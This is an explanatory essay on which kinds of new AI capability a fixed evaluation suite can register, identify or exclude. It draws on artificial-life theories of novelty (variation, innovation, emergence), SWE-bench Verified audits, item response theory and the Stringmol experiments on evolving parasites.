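# Which Kinds of New Capability a Fixed Evaluation Suite Can Detect

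## What a fixed evaluation suite records

An evaluation suite, or benchmark, is a set of tasks that researchers give to an AI system to measure what it can do. The suite is fixed if its tasks, testing conditions and scoring stay the same while the systems change, so that results from different times can be compared. Developers quote these results when they release new systems. Governments have started to publish guidance on producing them, but *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

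AI systems sometimes gain abilities that nobody had in mind when writing an evaluation's tasks. Whether a fixed set of tasks can detect such an ability depends partly on how new it is. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) sets out a scale of novelty for artificial life, the field that builds lifelike processes in software and other artificial media. Variation is novelty that an observer's current description of a system already covers, innovation is novelty that requires a new description, and emergence is novelty that requires new concepts to describe it.

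### Two meanings of "model"

In AI research, a model is a trained neural network, as in "language model". Banzhaf and colleagues use the word to mean an observer's description of some part of the world, such as a diagram, a set of equations, or a list of variables and their possible values. The question of whether a novelty "changes the model" could therefore be about either the network or the description.

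From here on, "model" on its own and "observer's model" both mean a description, not a network. "Language model" keeps its usual meaning of a network trained on text. "AI system" means the thing under test, which consists of the trained network and its prompts, tools, memory and surrounding code. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly write an agent as a pair (M, C), where M is a fixed language model and C is a changeable harness of prompts, code, tools and orchestration. Changing C produces a different AI system even though M stays the same.

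### Four frozen parts

A fixed suite consists of items, test conditions, a scoring rule and a summary score. The items are the tasks, each with its answer key or tests. The test conditions are the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, and the limits on time and computing. The scoring rule turns each response into a result, often just pass or fail. The summary score combines the results, usually as the share of items passed.

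An evaluation suite includes its test conditions as well as its items, so changing the conditions makes a new suite. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, in August 2024 and stopped reporting it in February 2026. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the conditions: a command line, two editing tools, no network access, and a cap of 2 million newly processed tokens (roughly, word fragments) per task. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the environments, the token limits and the scaffold (the software through which a network reads files and runs commands). When it retested key systems, their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI was right to give the upgraded version a new number and, by default, to chart only results from that version onwards.

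Even the list of items can vary between evaluators. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for one of its Claude systems. The effect is small, at most 3.2 percentage points when 16 tasks are left out, but a strict comparison has to allow for it.

The summary score also loses information. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about the validity of arguments. A set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on both. Some table questions were much harder than others, but results on each one were fairly consistent from run to run. On the argument questions, more of the variation was between runs of the same question. NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these items,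 from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of items adds uncertainty to estimates of the latter.

### One task from prompt to verdict

One SWE-bench Verified task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes `pyreverse`, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that `pyreverse` ignored type hints, the annotations giving the type of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show that a certain variable was a string.

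An AI system taking this item receives the complaint and a copy of Pylint from before the human repair. It explores the code, edits some files and submits a patch. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, software then applies the patch inside a sealed container, runs the tests and writes a report file for that task. There are two sets of tests, and the system sees neither. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the other already passes and should continue to pass. If the tests run, the task counts as resolved when every required test passes and unresolved when any required test fails.

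On this item the verdict is often wrong. The human programmer who fixed Pylint wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the complaint never mentions that name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that a patch that repairs the diagram with a differently named function crashes the test file at its import line and is recorded as a fail. Banzhaf and colleagues observe that when a model and reality disagree, a scientist corrects the model, whereas an engineer, whose model is a specification, repairs the thing built. A scoring rule follows the engineer's convention by counting the patch as wrong whenever it disagrees with the tests.

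Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that between 5 and 10 percent of the benchmark's items were invalid. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 system had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Because the audit covered only these hard cases, that rate does not apply to the whole suite, but the flawed tasks it found make up at least 16 percent of the suite (about 82 of 500). SWE-Bench Pro, the suite that OpenAI recommended instead, has similar flaws. The Decoder reports that one task's description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

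### Capability and performance

A recorded pass or fail describes performance, which is what a system did on a particular task under particular conditions. Capability is what the system can do under at least some conditions. A single genuine success therefore shows that the system has a capability, but a failure shows only that the test conditions did not bring it out.

The gap can be large. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 went from 62.3 to 70.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 reached 33 percent with their tooling, and DeepSeek itself reported 57.6 percent with a different scaffold. (A scaffold can fall on either side of the line between system and conditions. If it ships with the AI system it belongs to the system, and if the evaluator supplies it, it belongs to the test conditions. A report that leaves this open leaves open what its score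 is a score of.)

Elicitation is the search for conditions that lead a system to show a capability it has. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats elicitation as a separate experiment. Evaluators adjust prompts and settings on one portion of the items, typically 70 to 80 percent, and report results only on the rest. Without that separation, the adjustments may fit the particular test questions and overstate what the system can do. Too little elicitation understates what it can do.

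Identical prompts make two systems comparable, but a prompt that suits one system may suit another badly. The second system's score is then weak evidence of what it could do with a better prompt. The guide recommends always keeping the scoring constant and deciding how far to standardize the prompts based on what the evaluator wants to learn.

### Whether the score measures what its name promises

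Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe a personality trait directly. They judge a test by its construct validity, the degree to which its score is evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the term to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955.

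In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts apply the idea to 445 language-model benchmarks. The paper breaks each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. GSM8K, for example, tests multi-step mathematical reasoning (the phenomenon) with grade-school word problems (the task) and scores answers by exact match (the metric). Any link between these parts can be weak. Problems from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators contain numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on them does not predict success with awkward numbers. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

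SWE-bench Verified gives decent evidence about small repairs to well-known Python code, though its name suggests software engineering in general. Brand and Denain found that 87 percent of its tasks were bug fixes, that annotators expected about 90 percent to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. An AI system that newly learned to design a large program from scratch would have made a striking gain in software engineering, but its score might not change.

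### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Psychometrics also supplies a formula for how ability turns into passes and fails. Item response theory treats AI systems as test-takers, and its two-parameter version, which *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) credits to Birnbaum in 1968, gives the probability that a system answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, usually on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across systems. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability, on the same scale, at which a system passes half the time. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. The formula is an observer's model in the sense defined above, since it describes a system by one variable and an item by two.

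Take an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1. A system with θ = 0 has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1.5)), or about 18 percent. If an update lifts the system to θ = 2, the probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), about 82 percent. The same gain in ability looks quite different on other items:

| Item | Chance of passing at θ = 0 | Chance of passing at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 1 | 18% | 82% |
| a = 0.3, b = 1 (weak discrimination) | 43% | 57% |
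| a = 1.5, b = −3 (very easy) | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| a = 1.5, b = 6 (very hard) | 0.01% | 0.2% |

An item registers a gain in ability only if its difficulty is near the range of ability where the gain occurs. When almost all of a suite's items have become easy, the suite is saturated and its score no longer shows improvement. An item's discrimination also affects how strongly it responds to a gain. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts safe responses as correct answers, found roughly tenfold differences in discrimination between items within each of eight benchmarks.

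A question's fitted difficulty depends on which systems' answers were used to estimate it. When NIST estimated difficulties for a set of graduate-level science questions from the answers of 22 language models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question-writers' difficulty labels. The fitted θ also may not measure an ability in the full sense, even though it is called one in the formula. Kearns found that the capabilities that standard factor methods extract from benchmark results are often proxies for network size.

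Using a single θ also assumes that the same items are hard for all systems. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that different systems have difficulty with different items. It places systems and items on a two-dimensional map, so that the distance between a system and an item affects the chance of success, as does overall ability. This matters for detecting new capabilities because a change that helps on ten items and hurts on ten others may leave θ and the summary score nearly unchanged, even though the system now passes different items.

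### Registering, identifying and excluding

A fixed evaluation suite records item results and a summary score. It registers an AI system's new capability if these results differ because of it. It identifies the capability if the results also show what kind it is. It excludes a new capability if the results show that the system does not have it.

A suite can fail to register a new ability at any of the four parts. The items may not call for the ability, or the test conditions may withhold a tool it needs. The scoring rule can also miss it. In the Pylint task, a system that could not make the repair last month but can today gets "fail" both times if it chooses its own function name. And if the ability raises scores on a few items while scores on others fall, the changes may cancel out in the summary score.

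Identifying a new capability requires more than a recorded pass, because very different causes can produce the same pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors had judged almost impossible. One was a Django task whose hidden tests checked for a parameter that the task description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning identified the Django release that had introduced the parameter, so the pass at least partly reflected memorization of the published answer. OpenAI learned this by reading the reasoning, which the scoring rule does not use. Banzhaf and colleagues make a similar point about measures of novelty in artificial life. These measures track how abundant new components become, but they do not determine whether a component is new by variation, innovation or emergence, which depends on the observer's model.

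Ruling out a capability is harder still, because a system can have a capability without showing it. A row of fails counts against a capability only if the items require it, the conditions would have brought it out, and the scoring rule would have accepted it in whatever form it took. Chance can also produce a row of fails. A system that succeeds on a task in 2 percent of independent runs will fail all of 64 runs with probability 0.98^64, or about 27 percent. Sixty-four straight fails do make a success rate of 5 percent or more unlikely, since such a system would fail every run in fewer than 4 cases out of 100, but this result applies only to that task under those conditions.

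## Three kinds of novelty: variation, innovation and emergence

Banzhaf and colleagues devised their scale of novelty to define open-endedness, the capacity of a system such as biological evolution to keep producing new things. They objected that earlier definitions relied on terms like "novelty" and "complexity" that were also hard to define. Their own definition starts from the observer's model and the concepts behind it.

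### Models and meta-models

An observer's model covers the kinds of thing in a system, the properties they can have and the ways they affect one another. A diagram of the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions in living cells, is one such model. The concepts behind the diagram, such as reaction, metabolite and enzyme, make up its meta-model. Banzhaf and colleagues compare a meta-model to the key of a map. One key can be used for many maps, and the same concepts can be used to diagram other metabolic pathways.

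The choice of meta-model limits what any model built from it can describe. A biologist might describe a metabolic pathway with ordinary differential equations, using concepts such as concentration and reaction rate. These equations leave out where in the cell things happen and how chance affects them, while a simulation of individual agents that follow rules can include both. If the biologist then sees molecules gathering in one corner of the cell, describing this requires a different meta-model, because another equation of the same kind would also leave out location.

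People often don't write down their meta-models. Benchmark designers seldom list the concepts they worked with, although a reader can partly reconstruct them from the tasks, the categories and the required form of the answers.

### The definitions

In variation, or type-0 novelty, a variable that the model already contains takes a new value. For example, the average beak in a population of finches gets bigger, or the price of bread goes up.

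Innovation, or type-1 novelty, changes the model but needs no new concepts. When a new species appears in an ecosystem, an ecologist has to add it to the model, along with its population and its relations to other species, but the model already includes the concept of a species. In a very small example from Banzhaf and colleagues, a variable x is defined in the model as a whole number and then takes the value 0.5. Innovation also changes how much variation is possible afterwards, since a new species brings new quantities that can rise and fall.

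Emergence, or type-2 novelty, changes the meta-model. The main example is a new level of organisation, which appears when a group of things starts to act as a single thing. Single cells formed animals and plants, and people who pool their resources form a company. A description that includes only cells and populations of cells cannot represent a body. ("Emergent abilities" in language models means something different, usually abilities that appear as networks get larger.) *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) calls type-2 novelty "transformation" and leaves room for a type 3 and beyond.

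Economists can use the same scale. In *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024), the simplest novelty changes a parameter, such as a person's aversion to risk. A harder kind requires a new variable, and the hardest requires a change in the theory economists use to build their models.

Novelty that ranks low on this scale can still be important. A genetic algorithm is a program that searches for good designs by mutating and recombining strings of parameters. If the strings have a fixed length, it can produce only variation. Banzhaf and colleagues still credit genetic algorithms with creative and surprising solutions, because the possible combinations soon outnumber the elementary particles in the universe. An AI system could likewise become far more useful or dangerous through variation alone.

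### Why the label depends on the observer

The same event can be a different type of novelty under different models. If a species dies out, an ecologist who keeps it in the model with a population of zero records a variation, while one who removes it from the model, perhaps because the rest of the ecosystem depended on it, records an innovation. The arrival of a new species is likewise not an innovation if the model already describes the ecosystem as it will be afterwards.

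Levels of organisation depend on the observer too. To a physicist, a storm is a large pattern in the air and not a separate entity. Once it meets the legal definition of a hurricane, a government gives it a name and releases reconstruction money, which pays for dykes and canals. Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that whether the storm is a higher-level entity depends on the point of view.

This arguably makes the classification arbitrary, since an observer can get any label by choosing a convenient model. The paper's only safeguard is that the model must represent reality well enough to be useful, which leaves a lot of freedom. A stronger safeguard is to write the model down before looking at the new behaviour. Choosing the model still takes judgement, but the observer can no longer adjust it to make a finding look more or less remarkable.

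### Why only the first case counts as emergence

When the first entity at a new level appears, the observer adds a concept for that level to the meta-model. Another type of entity at the same level is then innovation rather than emergence, because the meta-model already contains the concept.

Banzhaf and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. An observer starts with a model that contains only cells, their neighbours and these rules. In this model, a cell coming alive or dying is variation.

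The observer notices small groups of cells that repeat a cycle of shapes, known as oscillators. The model has no place for a group that persists while its cells change, so the observer adds a level above the cells, which is emergence. The observer then notices gliders, which are groups of cells that travel across the grid. Gliders are as striking as oscillators, but the level for groups already exists, so adding them is an innovation. Collisions between gliders, which can create further patterns, are another innovation. Finally, the observer finds that gliders and oscillators can be arranged into a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer. This machine is made of groups of cells rather than single cells, so it needs a second new level and counts as emergence again.

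If the observer had noticed gliders first, gliders would have been the emergence and oscillators the innovation. The label therefore partly reflects the order of discovery. That is reasonable for tracking what an observer has had to learn, but it makes the label a poor basis for comparing the two patterns.

### Taylor's fixed starting point

Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, keeps the three types but calls them exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty, because "innovation" and "emergence" already had too many meanings. Taylor illustrates them with simulated evolving creatures. A creature with limbs of a new length is an exploratory novelty. Walking on legs is expansive if all earlier creatures slithered, because the observer already had a concept of moving forward over land. Flight is transformational if no creature had left the ground before.

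The larger disagreement is about what to compare a novelty with. In *Open-Endedness*, a short summary of the longer paper, Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues define the types of novelty relative to the system's current model and meta-model. Taylor proposes using the initial model and meta-model instead, meaning those the observer had when the system started running.

Suppose that one lineage of simulated creatures evolves flight, and an unrelated lineage later does so with a different kind of wing. Both are transformational compared with the initial description. Compared with the current description, the first is emergence and the second is an innovation, because the observer already has a concept of flight by the time the second appears.

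Taylor prefers the initial description because transformational novelties open up new possibilities every time they occur. The second lineage gains access to the air just as the first did, regardless of what the observer has learned in between.

However, Taylor slightly overstates the difference. He says that under the rival rule, once an observer has seen one major transition (separate individuals combining into a larger individual that reproduces as a whole), no later transition counts as transformational. Banzhaf and colleagues avoid this by treating every level as a separate concept, so the Turing machine in the Game of Life counts as emergence even though oscillators came before it. The two rules still give different results for repeated cases at the same level, such as the two flying lineages.

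The initial description is the better reference point for finding out whether a system is still producing major novelties at the rate it once did, while the current description is better for finding out whether the concepts in use today are adequate.

### Frozen and revised suites

A frozen evaluation suite has the same reference point as Taylor's observer. Its designers choose the tasks and categories before release, and evaluators compare every later AI system with those choices. A regularly revised suite is closer to the rule in Banzhaf and colleagues. When its maintainers discover a new ability, they can add tasks or a category for it, and the next system with that ability simply gets a score in the new category.

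Suppose a suite is released in January and its designers had no concept of some ability. One AI system shows the ability in March and another shows it in September. If the suite is frozen, it cannot describe the ability in either system. If the maintainers revise the suite in June to include the ability, the September system gets an ordinary score for it. The two systems may be equally capable, and they are treated differently only because the suite was revised.

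In a long record of results from a revised suite, surprises may become rarer because AI systems are producing fewer new kinds of behaviour, or because the maintainers have added concepts for the kinds that used to surprise them. Readers cannot tell which from the record alone. A frozen suite avoids this problem because its concepts don't change, but those concepts get older every year. Version numbers help a little because they show when a suite's concepts changed.

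A frozen suite resembles Taylor's observer only in its reference point. The observer watches the simulation and can recognise flight as something the initial model lacked, whereas the suite's software only applies its scoring rule. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) that a measure can fail when a system moves outside the model behind the measure. Someone who knows the original description therefore has to look at what the AI system did and notice that it does not fit.

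### The scale applied to a coding suite

Neither Banzhaf and colleagues, who wrote about artificial life, nor Taylor applied Banzhaf and colleagues' scale to AI benchmarks. Applying it to a coding suite extends their work and first requires an explicit model. For a suite of 500 software repairs, this can be the formula from item response theory in which an AI system has a single ability, θ. The observer's model then contains that ability and the difficulty and discrimination of each item. The meta-model contains the concepts of a test-taker, an ability, an item and a pass, and the assumption that a result depends only on one test-taker and one item.

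A higher pass rate is variation because the observer only has to record a new value. This is true even if an update raises θ from 0 to 2 and many more repairs succeed.

Now suppose that the AI system learns to repair concurrency faults, which are errors that appear only when parts of a program run at the same time and happen to interfere. A single θ no longer predicts which items the system will pass. The observer can fix this by adding a second ability:

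P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here θ₁ is general repair ability and θ₂ is skill with concurrency faults. The numbers a₁ and a₂ measure how much an item depends on each, and a larger d makes the item harder. This is an innovation because the model gains a variable for an existing concept, "ability". Banzhaf and colleagues give a matching example, in which a model with dimensions x and y gains a dimension z of the same type.

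A system with θ₁ = 1 attempts an item with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and d = 2. When θ₂ is 0, its chance of passing is 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27 percent. When θ₂ rises to 3, the chance becomes 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88 percent. On an item with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and d = 1, which involves no concurrency, the chance is 50 percent at both values of θ₂.

If only 10 of the 500 items are of the concurrency type, the new skill raises the expected summary score by 1.2 percentage points. A small general improvement, raising θ₁ from 1 to about 1.05, would have the same effect if the system passes each of the other 490 items half the time. Someone who sees only the summary score therefore cannot tell this innovation from a small variation. The item results might reveal the difference, because the innovation concentrates the gain in ten items while the variation spreads it over all of them, but someone would still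 have to notice that the ten items have something in common.

As an example of emergence, suppose copies of the AI system work on different tasks from the same software project and can all write to a shared disk. They begin leaving one another notes about how the code is organised. A copy that starts late now passes an item because of what an earlier copy wrote, so its chance of passing depends on the order of the tasks and on which other copies have run. Adding a third or fourth ability to the formula does not account for this, because every ability in it belongs to a single test-taker. The suite's designers need the concept of a team whose performance differs from that of its members, which is a new level of organisation.

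Once they have that concept, a new way of dividing the team's work is an innovation, and repairing more bugs is a variation. An evaluator who was already testing teams of agents would have had the concept from the start and would consider the notes an innovation at most.

### Boden's kinds of creativity

This way of sorting novelty is older than the artificial-life papers. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden had developed a similar scheme for creativity over several decades, and her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) names three forms: combinational, exploratory and transformational. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) explains that combinational creativity joins features of existing ideas, while exploratory creativity searches a space of possible ideas for valuable ones. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space itself. *Can computer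 models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that one's existing conceptual spaces had made impossible.

Taylor matches exploratory novelty with exploratory creativity, expansive novelty with combinational creativity, and transformational novelty with transformational creativity. The match between expansive novelty and combinational creativity fits badly, because combinational creativity combines existing things and Taylor's definition of exploratory novelty includes recombining existing components.

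Boden also distinguished between an idea that is new to one individual and an idea that is new in history. Taylor cites this as a parallel to the choice between initial and current models. Counting only the first case of a new concept resembles asking whether an idea is new in history.

The two schemes classify different things, however. According to Soros and colleagues, Boden's three forms are processes that produce novelty, and several of them may lead to the same result. Variation, innovation and emergence concern the description an observer needs once the novelty has appeared, which can't be determined just by knowing how the novelty came about.

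### What changed in the system and what changed in the description

People can easily confuse what changed in an AI system with what the observer's description needs. A system can rewrite part of itself without its new behaviour being novel in any deep sense, and a system that has not changed at all can still show something new. The grid separates the two matters, with rows for what changed in the system and columns for what the observer's description needs. All the cases are invented, and they use the coding suite and the starting model from above.

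| What changed in the AI system | Variation: a new value | Innovation: a new model | Emergence: a new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A second run gives 71 percent instead of 70 | An evaluator tries concurrency faults for the first time and finds that the system can repair them | An evaluator gives copies of the system a shared disk for the first time, and they leave one another notes |
| Its weights or surrounding code | An update raises the pass rate from 60 to 75 percent | An update adds the skill of repairing concurrency faults | An update leads copies to start leaving notes on a disk they already shared |
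| Its own way of changing | The system rewrites the procedure by which it improves itself, and its pass rate rises by two points | The rewritten procedure produces a skill that needs a second ability in the formula | Under the rewritten procedure, copies swap parts of their code and become a breeding population |

A simulation can show several kinds of novelty even when its rules never change. An observer of the Game of Life, for example, sees variation, innovation and emergence. Banzhaf and colleagues explain this by distinguishing an engineer's model from a scientist's. The engineer's model is the design from which a programmer writes the code, and it stays fixed. The scientist's model is the description an observer writes after watching the program run, and it can grow.

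Taylor similarly argues that the laws of physics and chemistry always allowed for flight and vision, so their appearance revealed a deficiency in the model of nature without expanding what was physically possible. In the same way, an evaluator who discovers a skill in an unchanged AI system learns something new about it, even though the system could have done the same thing the day before.

Changes inside the system still affect how long novelty continues. Banzhaf and colleagues doubt that a simulation with fixed code can keep producing innovation and emergence indefinitely, because the code cannot directly use the patterns an observer has found in the simulation. An observer may name gliders, for example, but the program still updates cells one at a time. In *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry*, Stepney and Hickinbotham (2020) found all three types of novelty in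 Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small programs that can modify their own code. The system itself could exploit some of them, while others were visible only to outside observers.

Systems that alter their own way of changing also appear in more than one column. Genetic programming evolves computer programs by mutating them, recombining them and keeping the ones that perform best. Abramsky and colleagues describe versions in which the mutation and recombination operators evolve too, which, among other effects, makes evolution more efficient. For an observer who was already measuring how well the programs perform, the better results are only variation. In another version, called self-modifying Cartesian genetic programming, the evolving programs can determine how many inputs they receive, so they can solve a whole class of problems rather than problems of a single size.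 This adds dimensions to the description, so it is an innovation for an observer who began with a fixed number of inputs.

A new mechanism of variation can also be emergence. Banzhaf and colleagues give sexual recombination as a possible example. But this too depends on the meta-model. If an observer's meta-model already includes the concept that mechanisms of variation can evolve, a new mechanism may require only a new entry in the model.

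Another reason ordinary changes to a system spread across the columns is that a small change at one level can cause a large one at another. Banzhaf and colleagues treat such a cascade as a single event and classify it by the highest type of novelty it produces at any level. One example they discuss is Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, in which the bacteria developed the ability to feed on citrate that had always been in their growth medium. The underlying mutations are variation in a model of DNA, but the result may be a new species, and so an innovation, in a model of the ecosystem.

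Training changes the numerical values of an AI system's weights. In a model that describes only the weights, every such update is therefore variation, even one that gives the system a skill its evaluators had never imagined. An evaluator can tell from a developer's records which weights or code changed, and so which row of the grid applies. To find the column, the evaluator needs a written account of what the suite's authors thought an AI system could do, and has to look closely at what the system did.

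## Why a measure can miss what its own model leaves out

Inspecting everything a system does takes a lot of time, so researchers would like a number that goes up whenever something new appears. Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024) argue that no such number can keep working for an open-ended system. Their argument also applies to fixed evaluation suites, although it proves less than it first seems.

### The argument in steps

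Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An open-ended system keeps producing innovation and emergence.
2. An innovation or an emergence is something that the observer's current model cannot describe.
3. An open-ended system therefore eventually moves outside any particular model of it.
4. A measure of the system's behaviour depends on some model, because it counts or compares things that the model describes.
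5. An open-ended system therefore eventually moves outside any particular measure.

The claim about models follows almost directly from Banzhaf and colleagues' definitions. Abramsky and colleagues explain that open-endedness requires more than variation because every dynamical system varies. But definitions can't show that any real system is open-ended.

A measure doesn't necessarily miss what its model leaves out, because a quantity can respond to things its designers never thought of. An electricity meter from 1950 runs faster when a household plugs in a games console, but its reading stays the same if the household digs a well. The console and the well are "outside the measure" in different senses, because the meter registers the console without showing what it is and doesn't register the well at all.

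A single innovation takes an AI system outside the evaluation suite's model, so even a system that isn't open-ended can cause this problem. If the system's novelties eventually run out, designers can revise the suite until it covers them all, but an open-ended system keeps producing new ones, so every revision eventually becomes outdated.

### The Stringmol experiment

Stepney and Hickinbotham tried several measures on Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small programs. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) explains that researchers often use such "automata chemistries" to study copying with mutation because a running program can stand in for replication. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg produced these Stringmol runs for *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021), to find out whether spatial structure protects replicating molecules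 from parasites.

A Stringmol program is a string of characters. Seven characters are working instructions, which do things like copy a character, loop back or cut a string. The 26 letters do nothing when the program reaches them, but they help determine which strings stick together. The researchers wrote the first replicator by hand, with 65 characters. It binds to another string, copies that string one character at a time and cuts the copy loose:

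R + C → R + C + C

Copying errors supply mutations. Strings also disappear at random, so a type of string survives only if others keep copying it. No task or score determines which strings do well.

A parasite is a string that others copy but that does not copy them. Parasites don't need copying code, so they can be short, and short strings take less time to copy. In earlier experiments, where any string could meet any other, fast-copying parasites soon drove the population extinct. The 2021 experiment put the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each string could react only with those in the eight surrounding cells. The researchers started 20 runs with 100 hand-written replicators each. Twelve died out, and eight were still going after two million steps.

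In these eight runs, the population and the number of species (groups of strings with identical sequences) generally grew. The average program got shorter at first in all but one run, but reactions hardly got faster, and in the second half of the runs both program length and reaction time mostly increased. The growth therefore doesn't seem to be explained by programs becoming shorter and quicker to copy. Someone who saw only these curves could tell that something had changed, but not what.

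Hickinbotham and colleagues followed the most common reactions in one run, instruction by instruction. One new behaviour they found was what they call self-scan, in which a replicator overwrites itself with its own code before copying its partner. This normally leaves the replicator unchanged, but it delays the copying of both replicators and parasites, which reduces the parasites' relative speed advantage. For example, if copying a replicator takes 100 steps and copying a parasite takes 20, the parasite is copied five times as fast. If self-scan adds 100 steps to both, the times become 200 and 120, and the parasite is copied less than twice as fast.

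Later replicators also had a check. A replicator passes control to the partner string and starts copying only if the partner's code passes control back. Short parasites without that code couldn't get copied. New parasites with the code soon appeared, and replicators evolved further checks. When the population was highest, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. While parasites were rare, replicators that had lost some of their defences did well, and parasites then returned.

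### Why the labels stopped fitting

At first, the researchers could classify each string as a replicator, a parasite or neither. *What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) describes how this classification became inadequate. A string can be a parasite on one partner and a replicator of another. In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined, one string had been a parasite on early replicators, but later replicators with the check did not copy it. The string stopped being a parasite because its partners were different, even though its own sequence had not changed.

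The copying code was also hard to locate. In the hand-written replicator, one string did all the copying, so the researchers called it "active" and its partner "passive". They dropped these terms when evolved programs began to jump back and forth between the two strings, and nobody could identify a stretch of either string as the copying code.

Stepney and Hickinbotham therefore defined the properties by the outcome of a reaction. String R replicates string P if there are more copies of P after the reaction than before, wherever the code is. Being parasitic then becomes a relation:

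parasitic(P, R) = repl(R, P) and not repl(P, R)

P is parasitic on R if R replicates P but P does not replicate R. For a population of 100 species, 100 labels used to be enough, but this relation has to be checked for 9,900 ordered pairs of different species.

The researchers defined other properties in the same way. In a hypercycle, two strings replicate each other but neither can replicate itself. In a "jumper" reaction, a string changes or disappears while a copy of it appears in a nearby cell, so the string seems to move, although nothing on the grid can. Some of these definitions depend on what two strings would fail to do, which a record of past reactions may not show, so the researchers took strings from the runs and worked out how each pair would react in both orders with mutation switched off.

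Stepney and Hickinbotham write that such properties can often be defined only after someone has observed them. They are right to say "often", because a careful analyst could have started with the relational definition of parasitism. People already think of parasitism as a relation, since a tick is a parasite on a dog but not on a beetle. It is much less plausible that anyone would have started with a count of self-scans. The case is good evidence that nobody can list every property in advance, but it doesn't show that every property had to be observed before it could be defined.

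### General measures first, specific ones later

Stepney and Hickinbotham recommend starting with measures that work on many systems, looking for the mechanism behind any change, and then building measures for that mechanism. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that Droop and Hickinbotham devised the main general measure used in the Stringmol study. This measure estimates how much evolutionary activity exceeds what chance would produce.

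For parasitism, the later steps meant writing a definition that was simple, covered the odd cases and could run as software. Applying the definitions to all the runs automatically was then fairly easy. This worked because the log files contained much more than the population curves. If the researchers had saved only the number of strings at each step, they could still have come up with the concept of parasitism later, but they could not have checked the runs for it.

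Other researchers have drawn different lessons from the argument. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) agrees that mechanisms should come first, because classifying a system as open-ended doesn't explain how it became so. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites Stepney and Hickinbotham while calling for more robust metrics. Channon and colleagues accept the need for system-specific measures but also want generally accepted ones for comparing systems. These aims are compatible because the two kinds of measure serve different purposes. A measure made for Stringmol's self-scan would be useless for comparing Stringmol with a system that has no strings.

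### What the general measures count

The best-known general measures are evolutionary activity statistics. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) used three of them: the diversity of a population, the activity of its new components, and the average activity its components have built up. They classified evolving systems by whether adaptive activity is absent, bounded or unbounded.

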